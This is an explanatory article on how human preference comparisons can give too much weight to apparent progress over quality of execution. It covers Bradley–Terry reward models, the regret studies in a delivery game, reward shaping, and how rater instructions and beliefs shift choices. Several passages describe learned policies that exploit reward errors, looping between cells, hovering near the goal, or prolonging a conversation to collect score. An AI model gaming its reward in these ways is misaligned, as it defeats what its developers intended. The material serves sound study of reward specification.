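# Apparent progress versus quality of execution in human preference data

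## What preference data are, and what would count as a bias towards progress

Preference data are records of which of two outputs or behaviours a person judged better. The two may be answers from a chatbot, programs from a coding agent, or videos of a robot attempting a chore. Raters, the people who judge them, may be paid contractors, researchers or ordinary users. Developers use the records to build a reward model, which scores behaviour, and then use its scores to train or select an AI system. The approach suits tasks where people can recognise good work but nobody can write a formula for it.

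Raters comparing a robot's attempts at a task may favour the one that looks further along, even when the robot did the work worse. If a robot moves a cup most of the way to a shelf but scratches the table, the progress is easy to see, while the scratch is easier to miss or forgive. A reward model trained on the raters' choices would reproduce that preference.

### From comparisons to a trained system

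In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. For each pair, a contractor chose the better clip, declared a tie, or said the two couldn't be compared. The researchers counted a tie as half a preference for each clip and left out the incomparable pairs. Contractors took three to five seconds per judgement on average.

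Preference data are collected in different ways. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a test of coding agents, people play two games that agents built for the same task and then vote. Evaluators in *RobotArena ∞* (2025) watch two robot videos without knowing which control program produced which, and must write down their reasons, because the project found that this made their labels more accurate. Chatbot raters usually see two answers side by side. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often not correct, since it only has to be preferred to the alternative.

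The usual way to get from verdicts to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item a score r and predicts the choice between items i and j from the gap between their scores:

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them.

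A reward model is a neural network that produces such a score from the text or video itself, so it can also score attempts that no rater has seen. During training, it scores both members of a recorded pair, and the training program computes a penalty, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The penalty is 1.31 if the chosen attempt scores one point below the rejected one, and 0.31 if it scores one point above. The program repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty. For video, Christiano and colleagues had the network score each moment of a clip and added up the scores to get a sum called the partial return.

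This procedure does not record why raters chose as they did. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, the score stands for whatever aspects of a response the rater was using. It therefore combines credit for finishing with credit for working carefully.

The procedure also tends to lose the strength of a preference. Lambert describes an early chatbot project in which raters used an eight-level scale, but the developers reduced the ratings to a choice between two answers for training. If nine raters in ten think one attempt very slightly better, the fitted gap in reward is about 2.2 points, the same as if those nine had thought it far better. A mild but widely shared preference for visible progress can therefore become a large difference in reward.

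The last step trains the policy, the program that chooses the actions or words. The policy acts, the reward model scores the results, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. Christiano and colleagues ran all the steps at once, so the policy kept acting while contractors compared new clips and the reward model was refitted. On a set of simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. A developer can also use the reward model as a filter without changing the policy, by sampling several candidate actions and executing the one with the highest score.

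### Progress and execution quality

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) filmed a robot told to lift a lid with two hands and "carefully put it on the table without colliding with the bowl". The hands lifted the lid and brought it towards the table, but the lid hit the bowl on the way.

Progress is how far an attempt has advanced towards the goal of the task, regardless of how it was done. Execution quality is how well the robot carried out the steps, including correctness, safety, smoothness, efficiency, and the absence of damage or retries. In this case, progress was high, but execution quality was poor in exactly the respect that the instruction had specified.

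Observers can measure progress and quality of execution separately. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) defines progress as the fraction of milestones achieved on a checklist for the task. It counts collisions, spills and damage as harm and records their severity, and it counts renewed attempts at a step as retries. For unfinished attempts, it also records whether the robot could still finish without human help. Among the successful attempts in its collection of about 2,300 robot recordings, 38.9% involved harm, a retry or both.

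*PrefO2O* (2026) makes the same separation with geometry. It measures progress as the distance from gripper to object at the start of a clip minus the distance at the end. It measures directness as the straight-line distance between the gripper's start and end points divided by the length of its path. Suppose two grippers start at the same point, 30 centimetres from a cup, and stop at the same point, 10 centimetres from it. Each has made 20 centimetres of progress, but if one moved in a straight line and the other took a 40-centimetre path, their directness scores are 1 and 0.5.

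Progress is harder to judge in written answers. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the monthly payment on a loan, the total interest, and the saving from paying the loan off two years early. One answer neatly presents all three figures, but they are all wrong because the chatbot used the wrong interest rate. Another gives the first two figures correctly, with a note that the chatbot could not finish the third. The first answer covers more of the task, but its figures don't help the borrower, whereas the robot's lid really was nearer the table. With text it is therefore safer to speak of apparent progress, the share of the task that an answer seems to cover, and to count errors against execution quality.

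### When the attempt that got further should win

Choosing the attempt that got further can be right. People who want a table cleared would generally prefer a clumsy attempt that clears it to an elegant one that doesn't. Many task owners write this preference into their instructions. Christiano and colleagues told contractors that the first priority for Hopper, a simulated jumping robot, was to move to the right, with height only as a tiebreaker. A contractor who picked an ungainly robot that had moved further right was following those instructions.

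Rewarding progress can even improve training. In the racing game Enduro, a learner that drives at random seldom passes another car, so it gets little to learn from the game's score. The contractors tended to reward any movement towards passing, and the policy trained on their judgements beat the one trained on the score.

The scoring rule in *RoboGrade* suggests how far the priority on completion might reasonably go. A completed task starts at 5 points, and an incomplete one at four times the fraction of milestones achieved. The rule deducts 2 points for severe harm and half a point for minor harm. It also deducts half a point for retries, or a full point from the third onwards, and another point for ending an unfinished task in a state the robot cannot recover from. A finished task with a retry therefore scores higher than any unfinished one. But a finished task with severe harm scores 3,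 which is less than the 3.2 for a clean, unfinished attempt that reached 80% of its milestones.

Someone else could set the penalties differently, and probably should for a robot carrying hot soup, so a claim of bias needs a reference standard. Progress bias means giving progress more weight, relative to execution quality, than it has under a stated reference standard. Without that standard, a weighting is only a preference, and it may be a reasonable one.

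The most direct standard for judging bias is what the task owner asked for. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) reports a preference study in which participants compared only clips where the robot had succeeded, and were told to consider how reasonable, stable, safe and repeatable its motion was. Under those criteria, even a slight tendency to prefer a clip merely because the robot looked further along would be a bias. But stated criteria rarely include weights, and a request for "safe and fast" doesn't specify how to trade speed against safety.

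Careful expert scoring can supply the numbers, but it is less independent than it looks. Navasardyan and colleagues set their penalties by asking people for feedback on candidate scores, so comparing experts with ordinary raters would not reveal a preference that both groups share. Later outcomes, such as whether the borrower's figures turned out right or the bowl survived, avoid this problem, but a careless robot sometimes gets a good outcome by luck.

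Tian and colleagues treat human comparisons as the ground truth. This makes sense for their aim of testing whether reward models agree with people, but by definition it rules out finding that the people were biased.

### A model with two weights

A small extension of the Bradley–Terry formula makes the definition precise. Let an attempt's score be a times its progress plus b times its quality, with both measured from 0 to 1. Then

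P(A preferred) = σ(a × progress difference + b × quality difference)

where each difference is A's value minus B's. Suppose attempt A has progress 0.8 and quality 0.2, like a robot that has nearly finished and broken something. Attempt B has progress 0.6 and quality 0.9. The progress difference is 0.2 and the quality difference is −0.7.

| Weight on progress (a) | Weight on quality (b) | Weighted sum | Chance that a rater prefers A |
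|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 − 1.4 = −1.0 | 27% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.8 − 2.8 = −2.0 | 12% |
| 6 | 1 | 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 | 62% |

Suppose the task owner intends weights of 2 and 2. Raters who shared those weights would still choose A about a quarter of the time, because the model allows for noise, so a single vote for A does not prove a bias. If the weights that best fit the raters' actual choices are 6 and 1, the majority choose A instead.

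Doubling both weights, as in the middle row, makes raters more consistent without changing what they value. The bias depends on the ratio of the progress weight to the quality weight. At equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in progress makes up for a loss of 0.1 in quality, but at 6 to 1 it makes up for a loss of 0.6. For this pair, A becomes the more likely choice once a exceeds 3.5 times b. The ratio also depends on the scales used to measure progress and quality, so intended and observed weights are comparable only if both use the same scales.

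Training makes matters worse than the 62% suggests. With weights of 6 and 1, a reward model that fits the choices well scores A at 5.0 and B at 4.5. A policy that maximises the score, choosing between the two, will make the robot behave like A every time, even though more than a third of the votes went to B.

The model simplifies by assuming that each extra bit of progress is worth the same as the last, while many owners would value the final step more or treat serious damage as disqualifying. It is useful because anyone who uses it to allege a bias has to state both the intended ratio and the observed one.

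### Where the extra weight can come from

Weights of 6 and 1 found in a dataset could have come from the rater's judgement, the instructions, what the display makes visible, or the learning algorithm. We can't tell which from the weights alone.

The word "bias" brings to mind the rater's own judgement. A rater may see the lid hit the bowl, know that the instruction forbade it, and still prefer that attempt because the lid is nearly on the table. Inattention can produce the same choice. Navasardyan and colleagues reviewed cases where raters disagreed with the paper's score, and found that the raters had sometimes overlooked brief retries or harmful events.

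A rater can favour progress over quality of execution simply by following its instructions. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) asks an AI rater to grade a robot video from 1 to 5 on the robot's progress in the task, so grades that track progress are correct. If the robot's owner also cares about broken crockery, the problem is in the instructions rather than the rater.

Raters can only judge what they can perceive. Christiano and colleagues used simulated robot tasks whose standard rewards include a penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. They removed this penalty because torques are not visible on video. Similarly, if a camera showed the plate but not the floor, a rater could not see nuts spilled on the floor, and the weight on quality would drop even though the rater cared about spills as much as ever.

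The algorithm can also add weight on progress with no rater involved. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) generates some of its training comparisons automatically, by marking whichever of two recordings has the higher progress label as preferred. It also trains the model to rate each frame of an expert demonstration by its position in the video, so that the halfway frame counts as half done. Less obviously, an algorithm may add weight on progress by treating a choice as a judgment of the rewards earned within a clip when the rater was judging how promising the final position looked, or how good the decisions were.

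Each source of bias has a different remedy, such as better attention or training for raters, a new question, another camera or a different loss. Telling the sources apart requires changing one while holding the others fixed. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, did this with a simple driving game. They taught every participant the scoring, then varied the information on the screen, the training in how to compare, or only the wording of the question. Each change measurably shifted choices in at least one version of the experiment, though the effect of wording alone was small. Because the participants had all learned the same scoring, some of what a preference dataset seems to reveal about its raters comes from how they were asked.

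## A delivery game that separates progress from reward earned

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran their experiments in a driving game from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022). The earlier study used the game to examine what people respond to when they compare two short clips. People might just add up the gains and losses during each clip. They might also notice whether the vehicle ends in a better position than it started from, which is a form of progress.

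Footage of real robots can't easily separate these possibilities, because nobody can put an exact number on how good a half-finished chore is. In a small game with fixed rules, a computer can calculate that number for every position.

### The game and its players

A delivery van moves one cell at a time on a ten-by-ten grid. Moving onto ordinary road costs $1, and moving onto brick costs $2. A roadblock adds another $1. A coin takes $1 off, which at best cancels the cost of the road, and coins never disappear. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep loses $50, and either event ends the trip. From every cell, the most profitable plan leads to the destination.

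The researchers wanted a task in which people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to work out the best route, as they would in many real tasks. They recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, and told them the aim was to make the most money for the van. Players first drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, then twice on the real map. Each player then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long, and answered "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers left out the "can't tell" answers.

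The analysis also left out most of the players. Of 143 people, 58 scored too low on a quiz about the rules, and another 35 at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 preferences. They understood the scoring and paid attention, so ignorance of the rules is unlikely to explain their choices, but this selection also makes them a less reliable guide to how an ordinary contractor would behave when busy.

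### Partial return, state value and regret

The researchers used partial return, state value and regret. Partial return is the sum of the rewards within a clip. State value is the total reward the van can still obtain from a position if it drives optimally from there. Regret is how much the clip's moves fell short of optimal driving.

In a game without chance, partial return and state value determine regret. Write R for the partial return, and V(start) and V(end) for the state values at the two ends of the clip. Then

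regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

The van could have earned V(start) in total. It has earned R and can still earn V(end), so its moves have lost V(start) − R − V(end) of that money.

Suppose the van is eight moves from the destination on ordinary road. The best plan costs $1 for each of the first seven moves and earns $50 on the last, so V(start) is 43. In clip A, the van drives three cells towards the destination. This costs $3 and leaves it five moves away, where the state value is 46, so its regret is 43 − (−3 + 46) = 0. In clip B, the van drives three cells in the opposite direction. This also costs $3 but leaves it where the state value is 40, so its regret is 43 − (−3 + 40) = 6. Both clips have a partial return of −3, so partial return doesn't distinguish the sensible driving in clip A from the poor driving in clip B.

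Now write ΔV for the change in state value, V(end) − V(start). Regret is then −(R + ΔV), and subtracting one clip's regret from the other's gives

regret(B) − regret(A) = (R_A − R_B) + (ΔV_A − ΔV_B)

The first bracket is the difference in reward earned, and the second is the difference in progress, measured in dollars. To predict choices, the regret model puts the whole sum into the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, while the partial-return model uses only the first bracket. For the two clips above, the partial-return model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. The regret model gives clip A a chance of more than 99%, before any adjustment for noise in the players' choices.

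This has the same form as the formula with separate weights for progress and quality. Partial return includes the costs of brick and roadblocks, so it represents some of what execution quality covers in a robot's work. Because both brackets are in dollars, the correct ratio of the weights is one to one. The game is unusually convenient for studying bias because its rules specify the task owner's intended trade-off.

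State value is also a better measure of progress than distance. A van that moves closer to its destination but has to double back around a row of houses may have made no progress. Knox and colleagues illustrate the same point with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car starts out about to crash and escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape lowers the return and the crash hasn't happened yet. Once the change in state value is included, the second clip ranks higher despite the visible damage.

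A van can also get ahead through luck, which complicates the definition. For tasks that involve chance, the researchers compare V(s), the value of the current state, with Q(s, a), the average total from taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. Regret is the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the clip. For example, a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability is worth 0.5 on average, while declining it yields 0. Accepting the gamble therefore has zero regret, even when it loses. A judge who looked only at partial return would rank the losing gamble below declining. The delivery game contains no chance, so it can't show whether players give credit for luck.

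### What the players preferred

The researchers deliberately included many pairs of clips for which the two models predict different choices. They then grouped the pairs by difference in partial return. Two groups, with differences of 1 and 2 dollars, had enough pairs for a useful test. In both, players tended to prefer the clip with the greater gain in state value. The rank correlation was about 0.3 or more (p < 0.0001), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. If players had considered only the money earned in the clip, the correlation would have been close to zero.

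The regret model also predicted choices better. Its average penalty was lower on choices the researchers had held back from fitting.

| Model | Average penalty | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |

The last column converts the penalties into probabilities, which are approximate because some players answered "same". Regret's improvement over guessing is slightly more than 1.5 times that of partial return. Neither model comes close to predicting individual choices, which is unsurprising because players can't reliably work out the best route from most cells.

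### Why this does not show too much weight on progress

The correlation shows that players cared about progress, but a player who only wanted to make the most money would have cared about it too. A player who ignored the change in state value would rate a van driving away from its destination as highly as one driving towards it. To show that players overvalued progress, the researchers would have had to find that players gave a dollar of progress more weight than a dollar earned.

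An appendix to the paper reports a model with separate fitted weights for the starting value, the partial return and the end value. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the regret model has weights of −1, 1 and 1, while the players' choices gave −0.53, 1 and 0.94. A dollar of end value therefore counted for slightly less than a dollar earned, and there is no sign that players gave end value too much weight when both clips start from the same place.

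The starting value, however, counted for only about half of what regret implies. If two vans each drive three cells in the right direction, but one began five moves nearer to the destination, neither has made a mistake, so by the regret standard they should tie. The fitted weights, before rescaling, were −0.18 on the starting value and 0.32 on the end value. The van that began nearer has a five-dollar head start, which adds 5 × (0.32 − 0.18) = 0.7 to its score and gives it a 67% chance of being preferred. Players seem to have given some credit for being further along, whether or not the van had earned its position during the clip.

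This tendency to favour the attempt that looks further along disappears when two robots attempt the same task from the same starting position, because the starting values cancel. It can matter when raters compare segments cut from different points in different rollouts, as Christiano and colleagues' contractors did. The weights come from a single fit to all 50 players, so the pattern could reflect a habit that everyone shares or a minority who ignored the start altogether.

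The game doesn't show how people judge faults that have no stated penalty, because every fault in it has a dollar cost that the players had learned. People who know that a roadblock costs exactly $1 may give it the right weight, yet still forgive a robot for scratching a table when the instructions don't say how much a scratch should count.

### How a learning algorithm can misread the labels

Even if raters weigh progress correctly, the learning algorithm can produce a bad policy from their choices. The usual algorithm assumes that raters judged partial return. When Knox and colleagues tried it on an initial batch of their human data, the driving policies it produced were always worse than moving at random. With an algorithm that assumed raters judged regret, the policies learned from the same data were always near-optimal.

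The likely cause is that the first batch left the reward's zero point undetermined. Both clips in a pair contained the same number of moves before any ending, so adding a constant to the reward for every move changed both totals equally and did not affect the predicted choices. But the constant can greatly change the van's behavior. If the learned reward for an ordinary move is +1 instead of −1, the van earns more by driving around forever than by reaching the destination.

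The researchers then collected extra comparisons to help the partial-return algorithm, including pairs in which one trip ended earlier than the other. With these included, both algorithms learned to drive near-optimally when they had plenty of data, but the regret algorithm did so more often with smaller samples. However, the regret algorithm has to estimate optimal behaviour repeatedly while it learns the reward, which is slow and would be hard to do for a household robot.

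Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examined this mismatch more closely in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. They gave computer-generated choices based on regret to an algorithm that assumed partial return. The algorithm then learns an estimate of the optimal advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much worse an action is than the best one available. It is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every other action.

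If the estimate is perfect, mistaking it for reward does no harm. The highest possible total is zero, which requires taking a best action every time. Learning also becomes easier, because the score for each action already reflects its later consequences. In the follow-up's simulations, an algorithm that learns by trial and error needed less experience with these scores than with the game's true rewards.

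Real estimates contain errors, and even a small one can matter when the policy can repeat actions. Suppose the algorithm scores the best action in each of two neighbouring cells at +0.1 instead of 0, so that driving back and forth between them earns 0.2 per round trip. A policy that maximises its total score will never deliver the parcel. If every loop instead has a negative total, the policy will end the task as soon as it can, even where continuing would be better.

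Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 runs on 90 very small maps. In each run, one policy took the action with the highest learned score at each step, and the other treated the scores as reward and maximised their sum. The two policies' results differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the most rewarding loop correctly predicted which policy would do better, and in the other two, both policies were near-optimal. So misreading the scores as reward was usually harmless, though these were toy maps with computer-generated choices.

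The follow-up also describes a partial remedy. The developer can extend clips past the end of the task, with a reward of zero for every extra step. This gives the algorithm a fixed zero point. In the simulations, it moved the best score in each state closer to zero but not all the way, so some loops could still yield a net positive reward.

Chatbot training mostly avoids the problem because developers usually treat each answer as a complete episode. The policy only has to choose the answer with the highest score, and scores don't accumulate across answers. According to the follow-up, this procedure makes sense if the score is really an advantage. The problem would return if a developer added up such scores over a long conversation, since a slightly positive score for each reply would reward keeping the conversation going.

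### Hovering near the goal

Using closeness to the goal as a reward can easily produce the same failure. Let closeness run from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at completion, and suppose a robot gets its current closeness as reward at every step. A robot that finishes at once earns 1 and the episode ends, while one that moves to closeness 0.9 and stays there for ten steps earns 9.

If the reward is instead the change in closeness, the robot that finishes earns 1, while the one that hovers earns 0.9 for getting close and nothing for staying there. Finishing now earns more, although both rewards use the same measurements of progress.

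The delivery players' choices suggest how human labels could produce a reward for being close to the destination. Because those choices depended too little on the starting position, the fitted weights favour a van that bumps uselessly against a house near the destination over one that does so far away. An algorithm that models such choices by summing a score for each move has to score moves near the destination higher, whether or not they lead anywhere. A policy trained on those scores might therefore loiter near the destination. This is an inference from the fitted weights, and whether the van would loiter depends on how the extra score compares with the penalty for each move.

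### The shaping theorem

There is a general result about which rewards for progress are safe. Reward shaping means adding a bonus to a task's reward to make learning easier. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a bonus leaves the optimal policies unchanged if it has the form

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before action a, and s′ is the state after it. The potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state, such as closeness to the goal. The learner multiplies future reward by the discount factor γ for each step of delay, so γ = 1 means that delay does not reduce the reward's value.

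Ng and colleagues also proved that if a bonus can't be written in this form, adding it changes the optimal policy in some tasks. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to such bonuses.

In tasks that end, the potential must be zero in every final state. When γ = 1, for example, the intermediate potentials cancel and the bonuses over an episode add up to Φ(final state) − Φ(first state). The policy doesn't control where it starts, so if every final state has a potential of zero, it can't change the total bonus. If some final states had a higher potential than others, the policy could earn extra by ending in one of them.

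The condition on endings changes the hovering example slightly. The version that rewards the change in closeness gives the finished state a closeness of 1, so it combines a shaping bonus with a real reward of 1 for finishing. To apply the theorem strictly, the developer would give a reward of 1 for completing the task and set the potential to zero both at completion and when the robot runs out of time. The hovering robot would then gain 0.9 as it approaches and lose it at the timeout.

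| Reward | Finish at once | Hover at 0.9 for ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness at every step | 1 | 9 |
| Change in closeness | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 for finishing, plus shaping with zero potential at every ending | 1 | 0 |

The theorem also explains why mistaking advantage for reward does so little harm. Ng and colleagues recommended using the optimal state value as the potential. In a task without chance or discounting, the shaped reward for a move is then r + V(s′) − V(s), where r is the task's own reward. This equals the optimal advantage, which is the move's regret with the sign reversed. Choices that follow regret therefore reflect the task's reward plus a progress bonus of the safe form. The danger comes from errors that break this form, such as the positive loops in the follow-up or the neglected starting positions in the human data.

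Shaping can safeguard learned rewards, but it preserves the faults of the reward it starts from. If the task's reward has no penalty for scratching the table, no choice of potential will add one.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

The regret model gives an attempt more credit for ending in a state with a higher value, which is the reward still obtainable by acting optimally from there. This assumes that the agent will act optimally, which the delivery game obscures. A rater who has watched a clumsy robot for an hour may not make that assumption.

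*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a car that can take two routes. One runs straight to the destination along the edge of a cliff, and the other takes longer but stays well away from the edge. A clip of flawless driving along the cliff shows the car closer to its destination than an equally long clip of the other route. That is real progress for a perfect driver, but a car that can only imitate the clip imperfectly may go over the edge, on that stretch or later, so the rater would do better to prefer the slower route.

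Suppose arriving is worth 100, falling is worth −100, and the position on the longer route is worth 90 to any driver. The position on the cliff road is worth 100 to a driver who never falls, but only 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 to a driver who falls 30% of the time. The cliff road is therefore better for the first driver and the longer route for the second. Two raters who agree completely about time and safety could still choose different clips because they expect different driving after the clip ends.

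Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the optimal advantage in the regret model with the advantage under the policy that the rater imagines the agent will follow. In their theory, the ideal belief leads raters to make the choices that produce the best trained policy. They also calculate how much loss a wrong belief can cause in a simplified setting where raters compare single actions without noise. If the rater's estimate of one action's value is off by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 can cause a loss of up to 10.

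The test used a grid of seven by seven cells, with a goal worth 200 and two cliff cells worth −200. The agent sometimes moved at random, and a simulated rater assumed how often this happened. When the agent never moved at random, the correct assumption gave an average return of 7.92, while wrong assumptions gave between 1.71 and 3.49. When the random-move setting was 0.5, the correct assumption gave −7.36, and assuming a perfect agent gave −8.45 because the trained agent had learned to walk too close to the cliff. Matching the rater's assumption to the agent's ability generally helped in this small world, but at a setting of 0.1, assuming a perfect agent gave a higher return than the correct assumption, 3.11 against 1.47.

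An experiment with people gives weaker support. Participants compared pairs of driving-simulator clips, one showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, one watched it drift across lanes and crash, and one watched nothing. Each group had 46 people after exclusions. Those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing, and the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

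Dandekar and colleagues interpret the difference as a change in beliefs about the car's ability. Participants who had seen the crash did write more negative comments about its driving. But the same choices could also result from a change in values, because a crash can remind people how much they care about safety.

The objection matters for any claim of progress bias, because how much credit progress deserves depends on who has to finish the job. A nearly complete stack of plates is worth a lot if the robot can place the last plate, but very little if the robot usually knocks the stack over.

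## What robot raters are told and shown

The delivery players had learned the penalty for every fault, but people who compare videos of robots usually get only a few sentences of instructions. What they can see depends on the camera and the length of the clip. Both the instructions and the video can bias choices towards the attempt that got further, regardless of what the raters value.

### Instructions that rank progress and quality

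Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a rule for each simulated robot. For the Hopper and the two-legged Walker, movement to the right came first, and height decided only rough ties. For the four-legged Ant, standing upright came first, and speed to the right was the tiebreaker.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, tested a new kind of reward model on similar robots but gave raters different priorities. Raters watched pairs of three-second clips and had to mark a robot down for certain faults even if it had travelled further.

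| Robot | Christiano and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Distance to the right first, then height | Mark down an unsteady landing, even after a longer distance |
| Walker | Distance to the right first, then height | Mark down slipping, one-legged walking or an imminent fall, even after a longer distance |
| Ant | Standing upright first, then speed to the right | Reach the goal in a maze, but mark down a fallen robot even if it is closer |

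Suppose one Hopper travels three metres and lands badly, while another travels two metres and lands cleanly. A contractor would choose the first under the 2017 rule and the second under the 2023 rule, without changing their mind about what makes a good jump.

The 2017 rule also implies that, in the model with two weights, the weight on progress must be more than ten times the weight on quality. If contractors treat a progress difference of less than 0.1 as a tie, any larger lead has to outweigh even the largest possible difference in quality, which is 1. Someone who saw only the labels might conclude that the contractors hardly cared how the robot moved, when they were following instructions.

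The same choice can therefore be an error in one dataset and correct in another. Kim and colleagues' rule forbids choosing a fallen Ant because it lay nearer the goal. In one pair of clips they show, a scripted labeller, which chooses by a fixed formula, picked such an Ant, while the human rater picked the one still on its feet. They take this as a sign that people balance several objectives better than the formula does. But the raters were the researchers themselves, and their own instructions required them to pick the upright Ant, so the example is weak evidence of what an ordinary rater would do.

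Giving priority to quality can also improve training. On the Ant task, policies trained on human comparisons did significantly better than policies trained on scripted ones, even when scored by the task's own reward. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the instruction to prefer an upright robot. The task's reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus helped less than the instruction.

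Even if raters follow an instruction to judge quality, the reward model may be unable to represent their judgments. The usual model scores each moment separately, but whether a landing was steady depends on several moments together. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on the Hopper and Walker tasks, policies trained with the usual model averaged 62 points with human labels and 80 with scripted ones, where 100 is expert performance. Policies trained with their own model, which takes earlier moments into account and gives some moments more weight than others, averaged 84 with human labels and 80 with scripted ones. However, most of the usual model's shortfall came from a single Hopper dataset with erratic results. The points also measure mainly forward speed, so they aren't a direct measure of how well the policies moved.

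The 2017 instructions were also meant to keep contractors from giving credit for a head start. For both robots and games, contractors were to "only decide" on what the clip actually showed. Those rating Atari games were not to care whether one player had more lives or had reached a more advanced level. The delivery players seem to have given this same kind of credit to vans that began nearer the destination.

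### Changing the numbers, the training or the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested how far a researcher can steer such choices in the delivery game. They tried to get people to choose either the clip that earned more money, a rule that ignores progress, or the clip with less regret, a rule that takes it into account.

In one experiment, the researchers showed each clip's earnings or regret beside it, without telling participants to use the number. In another, they taught participants to calculate the number and gave them practice with feedback. In a third, they changed only the question. The table shows how often choices matched the target rule, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

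| Change | People per group | Match with money earned | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 39 (money), 43 (regret), 42 (control) | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Different question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing the numbers had a significant effect for both rules (p < 0.01), and so did training in the same game. This isn't a practical remedy, though, because a developer who could calculate regret for a real chore would already have the reward function that the raters are supposed to supply.

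The training is more relevant to progress bias. Participants learning the money rule practised on pairs where the two rules disagreed, and the researchers warned them not to choose a van just because it looked likely to earn more later. Afterwards, the change in the van's prospects had much less influence on their choices. People can evidently learn to set progress aside, but these participants were not convinced that they should. They rated how often they agreed with the rule at an average of 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.3 among those who had learned the regret rule.

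The regret training did not carry over to a new game. Participants learned their rule in a game about a delivery van, then learned the rewards of a visually different spaceship game and compared clips from it. Those taught to count money earned followed their rule in the new game (p < 0.01), while those taught regret matched theirs no better than the control group. The regret group also found it harder to stay focused (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale) and rated their own ability to judge the quantity lower (4.6 against 6.0). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame mental fatigue. They add that untrained participants already followed regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

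The researchers then learned rewards from samples of each group's labels and counted how often the resulting driving policy was near-optimal. Showing participants the numbers generally helped with both rules. In the same game, training participants in the regret rule helped, but training them in the money rule gave poor results even though they had followed it well. The likely cause is the undetermined zero point described earlier, because few clips ended early. The results improved when the researchers added 50 computer-labelled pairs in which one van reached the destination early.

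In the new game, rewards learned from the regret-trained group produced near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from the control group, although the training had not made people's choices follow the rule more closely. The difference may be due to chance, since each group had ten people and there was no significance test on the learned rewards.

The question experiment, which varied the wording of the question, comes closest to what a developer could easily do. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking instead which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices significantly towards money earned (p < 0.05), while asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect. Both new questions led to near-optimal learned rewards more often than the control question did. But plots of people's choices show that they still favoured the van whose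 prospects had improved, whichever question they answered.

This suggests that a one-sentence instruction does not stop raters from giving credit for progress. The contractors who rated robots in 2017 were similarly told to judge only what they saw happen, and they may still have rewarded robots that seemed to be making progress. Nobody tested this on the robot clips, where the contractors also had detailed rules for each task.

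Another version of the question experiment added chance to the game. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another tunnel at random, so a good decision can end badly. Each group had ten people. As before, asking about decision-making made no significant difference. A different question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to draw attention to the result of the move, luck included, but it significantly shifted choices towards regret, which ignores luck. In the control group, 67.8% of choices matched the rule that counts luck and 65.9% matched regret, so the experiment doesn't settle whether people give credit for lucky progress.

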